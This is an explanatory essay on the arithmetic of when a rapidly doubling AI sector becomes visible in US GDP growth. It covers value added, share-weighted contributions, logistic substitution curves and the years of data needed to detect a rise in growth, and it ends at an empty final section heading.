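# When a rapidly doubling AI sector becomes visible in GDP: the arithmetic of shares

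## Why can a sector that doubles every year be missing from GDP growth?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services an economy produces in a given period. A new industry can grow very fast for several years and barely change GDP growth because it starts so small. Suppose a sector makes up 0.1% of GDP and doubles in a year. This adds output worth another 0.1% of GDP, so the economy grows by about 0.1 percentage points more than if the sector had not grown, for example by 2.1% instead of 2.0%.

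Hardly anyone would notice the doubling sector's contribution to growth, because revisions to the official estimates can be as large or larger. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) revised its estimate of 2025 growth down by 0.1 point, Quartz reported. Quarterly estimates are revised by much more. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% at an annual rate, a month after the first estimate. The doubling sector would have added roughly 0.1 point to that rate.

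So a flat GDP growth rate is weak evidence that a young industry such as artificial intelligence (AI) is economically unimportant. How weak depends on the industry's share of GDP, which in turn depends on what GDP counts.

### What GDP adds up

GDP can be measured by adding up what final users spend, the incomes that production generates, or the value added of every industry, and all three should give the same total. Value added is the useful measure here because it assigns each dollar of GDP to the industry that produced it. An industry's value added is its sales minus its intermediate inputs, which are the goods and services it bought from other firms and used up in production. BEA explains that the remainder pays for the industry's own labour and capital.

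Without that subtraction, statisticians would count the same work several times. BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a chapter of the agency's handbook, uses the example of a new car. The tyres would be counted in the tyre maker's sales and again in the price of the car, and the rubber in them would be counted a third time. In 2007 the sales of all US industries came to $26.2 trillion, while GDP was $14.5 trillion. Sales and GDP can also grow at quite different rates. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) puts the real growth of gross output, which is roughly total sales, at 5.0% in the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2% for GDP.

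AI has the same layered structure as the car. The AI sector here means the activities that produce AI: supplying the computing for it, developing the models, and selling AI services. The rest of the economy is everything else in GDP. Suppose an AI company sells $10 billion of subscriptions and pays $6 billion of that to a cloud provider for computing, and the cloud provider pays $1 billion for electricity. The AI company's value added is $4 billion and the cloud provider's is $5 billion, so the sector contributes $9 billion to GDP. The remaining $1 billion of subscription revenue belongs to the power industry. The two firms' combined sales are $16 billion, which overstates the sector's contribution by more than three quarters.

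Spending by American firms and households includes foreign goods, so BEA subtracts imports to measure only what the country produced. A $100,000 server assembled abroad adds $100,000 to investment and subtracts $100,000 as an import, so GDP doesn't change. Servers last for more than a year, so they normally count as investment and not as intermediate inputs. GDP is "gross" because it doesn't deduct the wear on such equipment. It therefore overstates the net income from an industry whose machines go out of date quickly. For that reason, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, expect data centres to add much less to net income than to gross income.

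### Growth in dollars, growth in quantity

BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023) uses a fruit stall to show the difference between nominal and real growth. The stall sells 10 apples at $0.20 in the first year, for $2.00, and 20 apples at $0.25 in the second, for $5.00. Its sales grow 150% in nominal terms, which means in current prices. Real growth, which excludes the change in price, is 100% because the number of apples doubles. Nominal sales are 2.5 times as large because the stall sells twice as many apples at 1.25 times the price.

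Statisticians usually can't count output directly, so they divide spending by a price index, or deflator. For the whole US economy in the third quarter of 2026, this turned nominal growth of 6.2% into real growth of 4.3%. "GDP growth" in the news nearly always means the real figure. BEA counts higher quality as greater quantity, so a computer that is twice as good at the same price counts as more output. This matters a great deal for technology, because real growth can far exceed nominal growth when a product improves fast and its price falls.

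Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 7% it takes about ten years, at 41% two years, and at 100% one year. A sector that doubles every six months is growing 300% a year.

The US reports quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is the growth that a full year at the same pace would produce. The 4.3% for the third quarter of 2026 means the economy was about 1.06% larger than in the second. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, US investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 104% in the first quarter of 2025. It rose by just under a fifth within the quarter rather than doubling.

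### Growth is an average weighted by share

Write *s* for the AI sector's share of GDP, *a* for the sector's growth rate and *r* for the growth rate of the rest of the economy. GDP is the sum of the two parts, so the change in GDP is the sum of their changes. Dividing each change by GDP gives

GDP growth = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

The first term is the AI sector's contribution to growth, in percentage points. If the AI sector is 0.1% of GDP and doubles while the rest of the economy grows 2%, the AI sector contributes 0.1 point and the rest contributes 1.998 points, so GDP grows by 2.098%. A sector that makes up 10% of GDP would contribute as much as the AI sector by growing just 1%.

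The same arithmetic applies to the fruit stall. Oranges brought in $3.00 of the $5.00 in first-year sales, so apples were 40% of the total. The number of apples sold then doubled, while the number of oranges fell by a third, from 30 to 20. Forty percent of +100% plus 60% of −33.3% is +20%, which matches BEA's figure for the growth of fruit at first-year prices. The doubling is easy to see in the total because apples already made up a large share of sales.

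Fruit output grows only 5.9% at second-year prices, however, because oranges have become more expensive relative to apples and so count for more. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two results, which is 12.7%. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *How to Calculate Contributions to Percent Change in real GDP* uses the previous period's share as the weight, as in the formula above. For a very small sector, the choice of weights makes little difference in a single year. Over longer periods, it matters that the shares are recent and measured in current prices. BEA warns that its inflation-adjusted dollar levels exaggerate the importance of computers, whose output has grown fast while their prices have fallen sharply.

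A contribution compares the sector with one that did not grow at all. BEA reads its own tables this way: consumer spending supplied 2.2 points of the 3.6% growth in the last quarter of 2003, so with flat consumer spending GDP would have grown 1.4%. For a fast-growing sector there is a slightly better comparison, with an economy in which the sector merely kept pace with everything else. Subtracting *r* from the formula gives

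extra growth = *s* × (*a* − *r*)

In the example, extra growth is 0.1% of 98 points, or 0.098 point. That is almost the same as 0.1, but extra growth is what an observer would use to tell that the economy had sped up.

The American figures for 2025 show how much the weights matter. After that first-quarter jump, investment in computers kept growing, at annual rates of 62% and 46% in the next two quarters. But technology investment as a whole was only about 4% of GDP. After subtracting technology imports, Carpinelli and colleagues found that it contributed about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to growth in the three quarters. Consumer spending grew far more slowly but contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points because it is so much larger.

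But if the sector doubles in a year while the rest of the economy grows 2%, its share of GDP nearly doubles, so the next doubling adds nearly 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth.

### Three meanings of "AI shows up in GDP"

People who argue over whether AI is visible in GDP are often talking about different things: spending to build it, sales of AI services, or higher productivity among the firms that use it.

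Spending on construction and equipment is the most visible of these. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributed part of the strong third quarter of 2026 to it. Investment in computers rose at an annual rate of 37.4% that quarter, and investment in software rose at 9.6%. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, also argued that AI was already affecting GDP through the investment boom, though its effect on productivity was still debated.

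Estimates differ widely even within this one meaning. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025 to information-processing equipment and software. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the effect of AI investment on GDP growth at "basically zero", according to TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*. Much of the difference comes from imports, which Hatzius subtracts and Furman does not. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate around 20% of growth over the first nine months of 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve estimate of 0.73 percentage points out of 2.1% growth. Net imports of computers and parts alone had subtracted 0.45 points.

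These are all estimates of demand for the inputs to AI, and much of that demand is met by builders and foreign factories. Sales of AI services are closer to the output of AI itself. Carpinelli and colleagues explain how the national accounts record these sales. A consumer's chatbot subscription is consumption, a foreign firm's use of an American data centre is an export, and computing that a company buys to train a new model can count as investment in research. They calculate that such revenue could soon add to GDP on a scale comparable to the investment so far. They assume that most of the services go to final users, but know of no data on the actual share.

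That assumption matters a lot, because a sale to another business affects GDP differently. Suppose a law firm with value added of $70 million starts paying $1 million a year for AI. Its value added falls to $69 million, the AI sector's rises by up to $1 million, and GDP does not rise. GDP rises only if the lawyers get more work done, or if people whose work the software replaced produce something else.

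That possible rise in output is the third meaning, productivity among users, and it is the hardest to see. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, accept that experiments on particular tasks consistently find gains. But when they sorted US industries into high, medium and low exposure to AI, each group's productivity trend had stayed fairly steady over time. They suggest that adjustment costs and bottlenecks elsewhere in a firm may absorb individual workers' gains, and they point out that past technologies raised measured productivity only years after the investment. Any gain that does arrive will appear in the output of law firms, banks and hospitals, and GDP data will not show that AI caused it.

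The AI sector's own output isn't reported separately either. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, note that BEA's detailed tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have no product category for AI alone. The sector's boundary is also partly a matter of choice, since one could argue for counting data centre construction as AI production. Any figure for the sector's size is therefore an estimate that depends on which activities it includes.

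### The question and its four inputs

The share arithmetic concerns the AI sector's own output. It leaves out the building boom, except where that spending pays for something the sector itself produces. It also takes the growth of the rest of the economy as given, so it ignores both the law firm's faster lawyers and the $1 million that moved from one column to another. This makes it a narrow calculation, but one that needs only four numbers:

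- the AI sector's share of GDP at the start
- the growth rate of the AI sector
- the growth rate of the rest of the economy
- the visibility threshold, which is the amount of extra growth at which the sector is said to show up in GDP

"Visible" needs a numerical threshold, because it could otherwise mean anything from a tenth of a point to a boom. Here the AI sector counts as visible once it raises GDP growth by one percentage point. If the sector doubles every year while the rest of the economy grows 2%, the extra growth equals the sector's share of GDP multiplied by 98 percentage points. The sector therefore becomes visible once its share passes about 1.02%. The share starts at 0.1%, so the next step is to calculate how many years it takes to reach 1.02%.

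## How many years pass before the sector shows up?

The sector takes about three and a half years to show up. To go from 0.1% to 1.02% of GDP, it has to become roughly ten times as large relative to the economy, which takes between three doublings (a factor of eight) and four (a factor of sixteen).

Counting doublings is only an approximation, because a sector that doubles every year doesn't quite double its share of GDP. GDP grows too, partly because it includes the AI sector. The difference is trivial at first, but ten full doublings would turn a share of 0.1% into an impossible 102%, so an exact calculation has to allow for GDP growth.

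### From shares to odds

The easiest way to do this is to compare the AI sector with the rest of the economy instead of with the whole. That ratio is the odds, which equal the share divided by one minus the share. A sector that makes up 0.1% of GDP has odds of 1 to 999. In a year the AI sector grows by a factor of 1 + *a* and the rest of the economy by a factor of 1 + *r*, so

odds next year = odds this year × (1 + *a*) / (1 + *r*)

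If the sector doubles every year while the rest grows 2%, the odds rise by a factor of 2/1.02, or 1.96, every year. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a share. While the sector is small, its odds and its share are almost equal, so the share also grows by nearly 96% a year. Later the odds keep growing at the same rate, but the share's growth slows as it approaches 100% without reaching it. The share therefore follows an S-shaped path called a logistic curve.

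Logarithms turn the curve into a straight line. The natural logarithm of the odds is the logit of the share, and it rises every year by ln[(1 + *a*)/(1 + *r*)]. That quantity is the growth gap, the logarithmic growth rate of the AI sector minus that of the rest of the economy. Here it is 0.673. The waiting time is then a distance divided by a speed:

years = [logit(target share) − logit(starting share)] / ln[(1 + *a*)/(1 + *r*)]

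The target share is the visibility threshold divided by *a* − *r*, which came to 1.02% earlier, or odds of 1 to 97. The logit has to rise by 2.332, from −6.907 to −4.575. At 0.673 per year, that takes 3.46 years.

### The base case, year by year

The table continues the same calculation for 12 years. Its inputs are a starting share of 0.1% and annual growth of 100% in the AI sector and 2% in the rest of the economy. The calculation keeps relative prices fixed, but in reality AI prices are falling, which makes it harder to choose a growth rate. The results depend on these inputs and are not a forecast.

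| Years from the start | AI sector's share of GDP | Extra growth over the next year (points) | GDP growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.19 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 0.38 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 0.73 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1.46% | 1.43 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 2.82% | 2.76 | 4.8% |
| 6 | 5.38% | 5.27 | 7.3% |
| 7 | 10.0% | 9.83 | 11.8% |
| 8 | 17.9% | 17.6 | 19.6% |
| 9 | 30.0% | 29.4 | 31.4% |
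| 10 | 45.7% | 44.8 | 46.8% |
| 11 | 62.2% | 61.0 | 63.0% |
| 12 | 76.4% | 74.8 | 76.8% |

The AI sector adds one percentage point to GDP growth after 3.5 years and two points after 4.5. GDP growth reaches 10%, a rate that no large rich country sustains today, after 6.7 years, just over three years after the first extra point. The AI sector makes up half the economy after 10.3 years.

These dates mark the start of the year in which growth reaches the stated level, so an economist with annual data would have to wait longer to see it. In the table, extra growth first exceeds one point in the year that starts after four years, and the full figure for that year would be available only after five. By then the sector's share would be nearly 3%, and growth over the next year would be on course to reach 4.8%.

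The AI sector can grow to half of GDP without the rest of the economy shrinking. In the base case, when AI reaches that share, the sector is about 1,200 times its original size, the rest of the economy is 23% larger than at the start, and GDP is about 2.4 times as large.

### Which inputs move the date most?

The date depends only weakly on the sector's starting share. If that share is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the sector takes 6.9 years to add one point to growth, which is 3.4 years longer. A further tenfold reduction would add another 3.4 years, because the waiting time depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. The sector's boundary is uncertain, but an error of a factor of two in its measured size moves the date by only about a year.

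The sector's growth rate matters far more. In the next table, the rest of the economy still grows at 2% and the threshold is still one percentage point.

| Annual growth of the AI sector | Share needed | Years from a 0.01% share | Years from a 0.1% share | Years from 0.1% to half of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.57% | 24.4 | 14.9 | 28.5 |
| 50% | 2.08% | 13.9 | 7.9 | 17.9 |
| 100% | 1.02% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
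| 200% | 0.51% | 3.6 | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| 300% | 0.34% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 5.1 |

If the sector grows 30% a year instead of doubling, it takes about 15 years to add one percentage point to GDP growth. The ratio of its output to the rest of GDP rises by 27% a year instead of 96%, which alone would stretch the wait from 3.5 years to 9.6. Each percent of GDP in the sector also adds only 0.28 points of extra growth instead of 0.98, so the share it must reach rises from 1.02% to 3.57%, which adds the other five years.

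When the sector is doubling, growth in the rest of the economy hardly affects the wait, which is 3.3 years if the rest doesn't grow and 3.6 years if it grows 4%. When the sector grows at 30%, the same change lengthens the wait from 13.5 years to 16.5, because the rest of the economy's growth is then larger relative to the sector's. Halving the threshold to half a point brings the base-case date forward by about a year.

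In some cases, the sector never shows up. Even if it became the whole economy, it could not add more than *a* − *r* to growth. A sector that grows 2.9% while everything else grows 2% will therefore never add a full point.

The formula assumes constant growth rates, but growth can vary from year to year without changing the sector's final share, as long as the yearly growth gaps add up to the same total. This is because each year's gap adds to the logit of the share. A sector that grows 300% one year and not at all the next has the same odds after every second year as one that doubles annually. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, derived a similar result for competing technologies, whose market shares depend on their average relative advantage because fluctuations smooth out. The target share, however, depends on how fast the sector is growing when it gets there. A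 sector that reaches 1.02% of GDP in a flat year adds nothing to growth that year. This arithmetic also doesn't show whether the average gap can stay large for long enough.

### Why GDP growth accelerates when neither part does

In the base case, the AI sector and the rest of the economy each grow at a constant rate, yet GDP growth climbs from 2.1% to 77%. All of the acceleration comes from the AI sector's growing weight in the average. *Adaptive Economic Growth* (Metcalfe, Foster and Ramlogan, 2003), an evolutionary theory of growth, makes the general point that average growth must change when an economy's structure changes, even if every industry's own growth rate is taken as given.

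The speed of the acceleration has a simple formula in continuous time, where growth rates are logarithmic and apply at each instant. GDP growth is the growth of the rest of the economy plus *s* times the growth gap. The AI sector therefore outgrows GDP by (1 − *s*) times the gap, which is also the growth rate of its share. Multiplying by the share itself gives

change in the share per year = gap × *s*(1 − *s*)

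Each unit of share that moves from the rest of the economy to the AI sector raises GDP growth by the gap. Multiplying by the gap once more gives

change in GDP growth per year = gap² × *s*(1 − *s*)

The wider the gap between the sector's growth rate and that of the rest of the economy, the faster the sector gains share and the more each gain adds to GDP growth. So at the same share, half the gap gives only a quarter of the acceleration.

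The right-hand side is also the variance of growth rates across the economy, with each part weighted by its share. The AI sector grows faster than the average by (1 − *s*) × gap, and the rest grows slower by *s* × gap. Squaring these distances, weighting them by *s* and 1 − *s*, and adding the results gives *s*(1 − *s*) × gap². So an economy cannot speed up this way if all its parts grow at the same rate or if it consists almost entirely of its fastest part.

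In the base case, the squared gap is 0.453. GDP growth rises by 0.05 percentage points a year when the sector's share is 0.1%, by 0.45 points at 1%, and by 4.1 points at 10%. The acceleration peaks at 11.3 points a year when the share is one half, then falls back to 4.1 at 90%. These figures are in logarithmic points. The first table uses ordinary percentages, and there the largest jump in growth is 16 points, from the year that begins after 10 years to the year that begins after 11.

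GDP growth rises fastest when the AI sector's share is one half, because the average can rise only as weight moves from the slow part of the economy to the fast part. Early on, the fast sector is too small to gain much weight, even though its own growth rate is enormous. Late in the process, little of the slow economy is left to lose weight. The product *s*(1 − *s*) is largest when the two parts are equal. GDP growth keeps rising after that point, towards the AI sector's rate.

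### Natural selection follows the same equation

Biologists use the same mathematics to describe how a fast-reproducing type spreads through a population. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) starts with several kinds of self-replicating entity, each with its own growth rate, or fitness. Differentiating each kind's fraction of the total gives the replicator equation, in which the fraction's growth rate is that kind's fitness minus the population's mean fitness. Replacing fitness with a sector's growth rate and population with GDP gives the equation for the AI sector's share.

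An earlier form of the variance result comes from the geneticist Ronald Fisher, who stated in 1930 as a "fundamental theorem" that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. A long controversy followed, because the simple reading, that mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance, holds only under restrictive conditions. Baez splits the change in mean fitness into two terms. One comes from changes in each type's share of the population and always equals the variance. The other comes from changes in the types' fitnesses and is zero if those are constant. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) describes systems in which growth depends on the mix of types, so mean fitness can rise and fall in a repeating cycle without any long-run gain.

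For GDP, the second term means that slower growth in the AI sector offsets at least part of the effect of its rising share. If the sector is small and doubles in one year, its growth would have to drop to about 52% the next year to keep extra growth from rising. If it starts by growing 30%, a drop to 24% would be enough.

The waiting-time formula also appears in biology. In *Population Genetics and Evolution*, Krug (2018) calculates how long the descendants of one individual that reproduces slightly faster than the rest take to spread through a population. Most of the time passes while either the new type or the old one is rare. In a population of a million, the formula puts about a third of the time before the new type reaches 1%, a third between 1% and 99%, and a third after that. If an observer first notices the new type at 1%, it has already been spreading for about as long as it will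 take to go from 1% to 99%.

Krug adds that a new type with a small advantage usually dies out by chance while it is rare, and its probability of surviving is roughly equal to the size of the advantage. The smooth curve leaves out this risk, and the formula for the time to takeover describes only the types that survived. Young industries can fail too, so the 3.5 years apply to a sector that keeps growing and don't measure how many sectors do.

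### Fisher and Pry's substitution curves

The logistic curve entered the study of technology through work on how new products spread. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, credit Griliches with one of the first such studies, which found in 1957 that hybrid corn replaced traditional seed along similar S-shaped curves in different US states. Mansfield then studied 12 industrial innovations and found that firms adopted the more profitable ones faster and those requiring more investment more slowly. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) traces models of substitution between technologies to Mansfield's 1961 work and Fisher and Pry's a decade later.

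Fisher (not the geneticist) and Pry proposed in *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971) that a new technology's market share follows the equation derived above for the share of GDP. Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, set out the model's assumptions: many technical advances are new ways of meeting an existing need, the new way often replaces the old one completely, and the growth rate of its share is proportional to the share the old way still holds. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises in a straight line over time, which makes the model easy to test on a graph.

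Fisher and Pry tested their model on 17 substitutions and found that it fit very well. For each one they measured the takeover time, the years the new product took to go from 10% to 90% of the market. Peterka's summary of their results lists 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber, 42 for open-hearth steelmaking replacing the Bessemer process, and 10.5 for the basic oxygen furnace replacing the open hearth. The rubber data deviated most from the model because of a large wartime effort to promote synthetic rubber.

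The base case is extreme compared with these histories. A sector that doubles every year while the rest of the economy grows 2% goes from 10% to 90% of GDP in 6.5 years, which is faster than steelmakers switched to the basic oxygen furnace. If the AI sector gained on the rest of the economy as fast as that furnace replaced older ones, it would grow about 55% a year, and starting from 0.1% of GDP it would take 7 years to add one percentage point to growth. At the pace synthetic rubber replaced natural rubber, it would take 65 years.

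The comparison is limited because Fisher and Pry's products competed to meet the same need, while the AI sector doesn't compete with all of GDP in that way. But the mathematics allows the product losing share to keep growing. Peterka gives the example of Japan between 1950 and 1957, when demand for cleaning products grew fast enough for both soap and synthetic detergents to grow while detergents gained share.

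Peterka also offers an economic reason for the straight lines. Suppose each technology pays for its own expansion out of the difference between the market price and its production cost. Its growth rate is then its profit per unit divided by the investment needed to add a unit of capacity. If the price and the required investment are the same for both technologies, subtracting one growth rate from the other removes the price and leaves only the difference in costs. This explains why market shares follow smoother paths than total sales, because events that raise or lower demand for everyone cancel out. Likewise, a recession that reduced the growth factors of the AI sector and the rest of the economy by the same proportion would lower GDP growth without changing the path of the odds.

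The speed of substitution therefore depends on the difference between competitors, and a technology can improve quickly without gaining share quickly. Fisher and Pry wrote, in a passage quoted in *Killer Technologies* (2019), that this speed measures the "unbalance" between the competitors and is "not a simple measure of the pace of technical advance".

### How far to trust a straight line

A good fit to the past doesn't show that the slope is a fixed property of the technology. *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes* (2012) derives the logistic curve as the special case of two competing technologies, and warns that the time constant is hard to interpret without knowing investors' preferences. Dattee and colleagues object that the classical models ignore changes in an innovation's price and performance as it spreads. Metcalfe and colleagues'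 theory poses a problem for the GDP formula, which takes the growth rates of the sector and the rest of the economy as given. In their theory, productivity gains in one industry raise incomes, which raise demand for the output of others, so no industry's growth rate can be fixed independently of the rest.

The early part of the curve matters most for the date of visibility, and it may not be exponential. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) found that early growth in its data followed a power law, in which output rises with a fixed power of elapsed time. Under a power law, the growth rate falls from the start. If output rises with the cube of time, for example, it grows 700% between the first year and the second, but only 95% between the fourth and the fifth. A forecast that held an early growth rate constant would then put the date of visibility much too early.

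Energy provides the longest test. Marchetti and Nakicenovic examined about 300 cases, from the whole world down to electric utilities, and reported a consistently good fit once they had extended the model to more than two competitors. Using only data from before 1940, Marchetti had reproduced oil's share of US energy up to 1970 to within one percent, according to Peterka. The extrapolations beyond the 1970s were less accurate. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected coal to fade relatively quickly, but *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) reports that the substitution pattern, which had held for more than a century, broke down in the mid-1980s. The shares of oil, gas, coal, nuclear power and hydropower then stayed roughly constant.

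Marchetti and Nakicenovic warned against extrapolating from a new technology's first years. Outside money, which they called an "investment in faith", often pushes it into the market very fast. Its growth then slows when it has to support itself, usually at 2% or 3% of the market, though natural gas tended to keep its early pace up to about 10%. Fisher and Pry also claimed that a substitution would run to completion only once it had progressed "as far as a few percent". These are percentages of an energy or product market, so they don't transfer directly to GDP. If the AI sector's growth did slow in a similar way at 2% or 3% of GDP, the first date in the base case wouldn't change, because one extra point of growth needs a share of only 1.02%. The date for 10% GDP growth would come later, because that needs a share of 8.2%.

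## How much extra growth is needed before anyone can detect it?

If AI raised growth by a steady one percentage point, economists would need about nine years of data to be reasonably sure of it. If it raised growth by three points, one year of data would be enough. Both time spans depend on how much GDP growth varies for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How much GDP growth varies

From 1999 to 2022, quarterly real growth had a standard deviation of 5.20 percentage points at an annual rate, according to *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024), a BEA study. The standard deviation measures how far growth typically lies from its average. The collapse and rebound of 2020 inflate this figure. Annual growth is steadier because good and bad quarters partly cancel out. Its standard deviation, calculated from BEA's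 annual growth rates, was about 1.5 points from 1999 to 2019 and about 1.9 from 1999 to 2022.

Revisions add more uncertainty. BEA publishes its first estimate a month after the quarter ends, and on average that estimate differs from the latest one by 1.21 points. The second and third estimates, published over the following two months, are hardly any closer, because much of the better source data arrives one to three years later. BEA also changes its definitions and methods about every five years. Upward and downward revisions to the first estimate have cancelled out almost exactly, so it has not been biased.

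The average revision to annual GDP growth is 0.37 percentage points. The AI sector adds about that much to growth in the third year of the base case, in which it starts at 0.1% of GDP and doubles every year.

BEA does not publish a margin of error for GDP because the estimates combine surveys, tax records and other administrative data, and nobody observes the true figure. Instead, BEA studies revisions, which show how well early estimates agree with later ones. From past revisions, Fixler and colleagues calculate that the change in real growth between the first and second estimates should fall between −0.87 and +1.07 points 90% of the time. The upward revision of 0.9 points for the third quarter of 2026 was near the top of that range.

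### How long it takes to detect a constant rise

Suppose growth has averaged 2% for decades and then moves permanently to 3%. In any single year, the extra point is smaller than the ordinary variation of 1.5 points. Averaging over several years helps because the random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years. With nine years of data, that variation falls from 1.5 points to 0.5, which is the standard error of the average.

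A common convention is to accept a change as real once it is at least two standard errors in size, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20. The wait is then

years needed = (2 × noise / rise)²

With noise of 1.5 points, a one-point rise in growth takes nine years to detect. A half-point rise takes 36 years, a two-point rise takes just over two years, and a three-point rise takes one year.

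Nine years is an optimistic estimate, because random variation is as likely to push the measured rise below two standard errors as above it. Economists would therefore have only an even chance of detecting the change after nine years, and would need about 18 years for an 80% chance. The formula also assumes that they know the old average exactly. If they had to estimate it from 20 years of data, they would need about 16 years of new data instead of nine. With only nine years of earlier data, no amount of later data would be enough.

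The rise also has to last that long. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a research paper from Australia's central bank, notes that economists' views of long-run US productivity growth have changed quickly. It concludes that the underlying rate changes often, is hard to identify at the time, or both.

### How long past shifts took to recognise

Economists usually look for changes in long-run growth in labour productivity (output per hour of work). *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) describes two large shifts. US productivity grew about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, slowed to about 1.5% in the 1970s, and returned to nearly 3% in the late 1990s. The standard deviation of annual productivity growth was about as large as the shifts, and the formula gives four years when noise and rise are equal.

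The 1990s acceleration took about that long to recognise. Economists now date it to the middle of the decade, but official and private forecasters barely changed their estimates of long-run productivity growth until 1999 or 2000:

| Estimate published early in | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
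| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Edge and colleagues collected the figures available to forecasters each January and found no sign of an acceleration in the data through 1998. In January 1997, official data showed productivity growth of 0.7% for 1996. By January 2000, that figure had been revised to 2.7%. Part of the revision came from changes in how the national accounts measured output.

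The productivity slowdown of the 1970s took longer to detect. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, estimated long-run productivity growth at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977. It didn't cut its estimate to 1.5% until 1979, about six years after economists now say the slowdown began.

A simple rule reproduces this gradual learning. Each year, the forecaster moves the estimate of trend productivity growth 11.5% of the way towards the latest growth figure. The rule is a version of the Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a signal from noise. If growth rose permanently by one percentage point, the estimate would on average take almost six years to rise by half a point. John Williams, who co-wrote the paper two decades earlier and is now president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time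 Policymaking* (2026) that the rule still tracks professional forecasts closely, including those made since it was devised.

Combining productivity figures with other data can reveal a change in trend growth sooner. Kahn and Rich's 2006 New York Fed article, *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, reports that quarterly productivity growth had been either negative or above 5% in 43% of quarters since 1947. They therefore added hourly pay and consumer spending, which should follow the same long-run trend as productivity but fluctuate differently in the short run. Their model estimates the probability that the economy is in a high-growth period, with a trend of 2.9%, or a low-growth one, with 1.3%. Using only the data available at the time, it would have detected within two years the acceleration that it dates to 1997. Their conference paper, *Tracking the new economy*, found that productivity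 data alone gave insufficient evidence of the shifts.

That test was easier than a real one, because Kahn and Rich built the model after the acceleration had become clear. In their 2006 article, the model began to indicate a return to low growth from mid-2005, because pay seemed to be rising slowly. Revised data then showed faster pay growth, the signal faded, and they concluded that the trend was still strong. But the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) now dates the end of the high-growth period to 2005, so the first signal was right and the revisions hid the slowdown for a while. By this dating, the fast growth lasted about eight years, so a one-point rise of the same length would have ended before the nine-year test was complete.

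In January 2025 the model gave a 41% probability that high growth had returned. The Cleveland Fed economists expected to need at least one more quarter of data, and probably several, for a clearer answer.

### Why a doubling sector is different

In all of these episodes, the shift reached a point or two and then stopped growing, so economists could only wait for more years of data. In the base case, the signal nearly doubles every year and the noise does not, so the signal soon exceeds the noise.

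A strict observer might ignore extra growth of less than three percentage points in one year, which is twice the normal variation of 1.5 points. Requiring three points instead of one delays detection in the base case from about 3.5 years to 5.1. Each doubling of the threshold adds only about one year, because the sector's contribution to growth doubles about once a year.

If GDP growth were twice as noisy, detecting a constant one-point rise would take 36 years instead of nine. A doubling sector would have to add six points to growth to stand out in a single year, but this would delay its detection only from 5.1 years to 6.2.

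Averaging over several years is essential for detecting a constant rise in growth, but it helps much less here because the early years contain so little of the effect that they mostly dilute it. Over the first six years of the base case, extra growth averages 0.9 points, or about 1.5 standard errors. In the sixth year alone, it is 2.8 points, or 1.8 standard deviations.

The forecasters' updating rule would also do badly. In the base case, it would have raised the estimate of trend GDP growth by only 1.1 points after seven years, even though growth in the seventh year was 5.3 points above normal. The rule suits trends that change rarely and by small amounts. People who had learned to distrust one good year could be slow to accept a real acceleration.

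Some caution would be reasonable after a single year of exceptional growth, because it can have causes other than AI. US growth of about 6% in 2021 was well over three percentage points above normal, but it was a rebound from the Covid recession. A second year of data would usually be enough to tell a rebound from a doubling sector, since a rebound fades while a doubling sector adds nearly twice as much to growth as it did the year before.

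All this depends on very fast growth. If the AI sector grows 30% a year, raising the threshold from one point to three delays detection by almost five years, from 14.9 years to 19.7. The slower the sector grows, the more the problem resembles the one forecasters faced in the 1970s and 1990s.

### Detecting an acceleration and attributing it to AI

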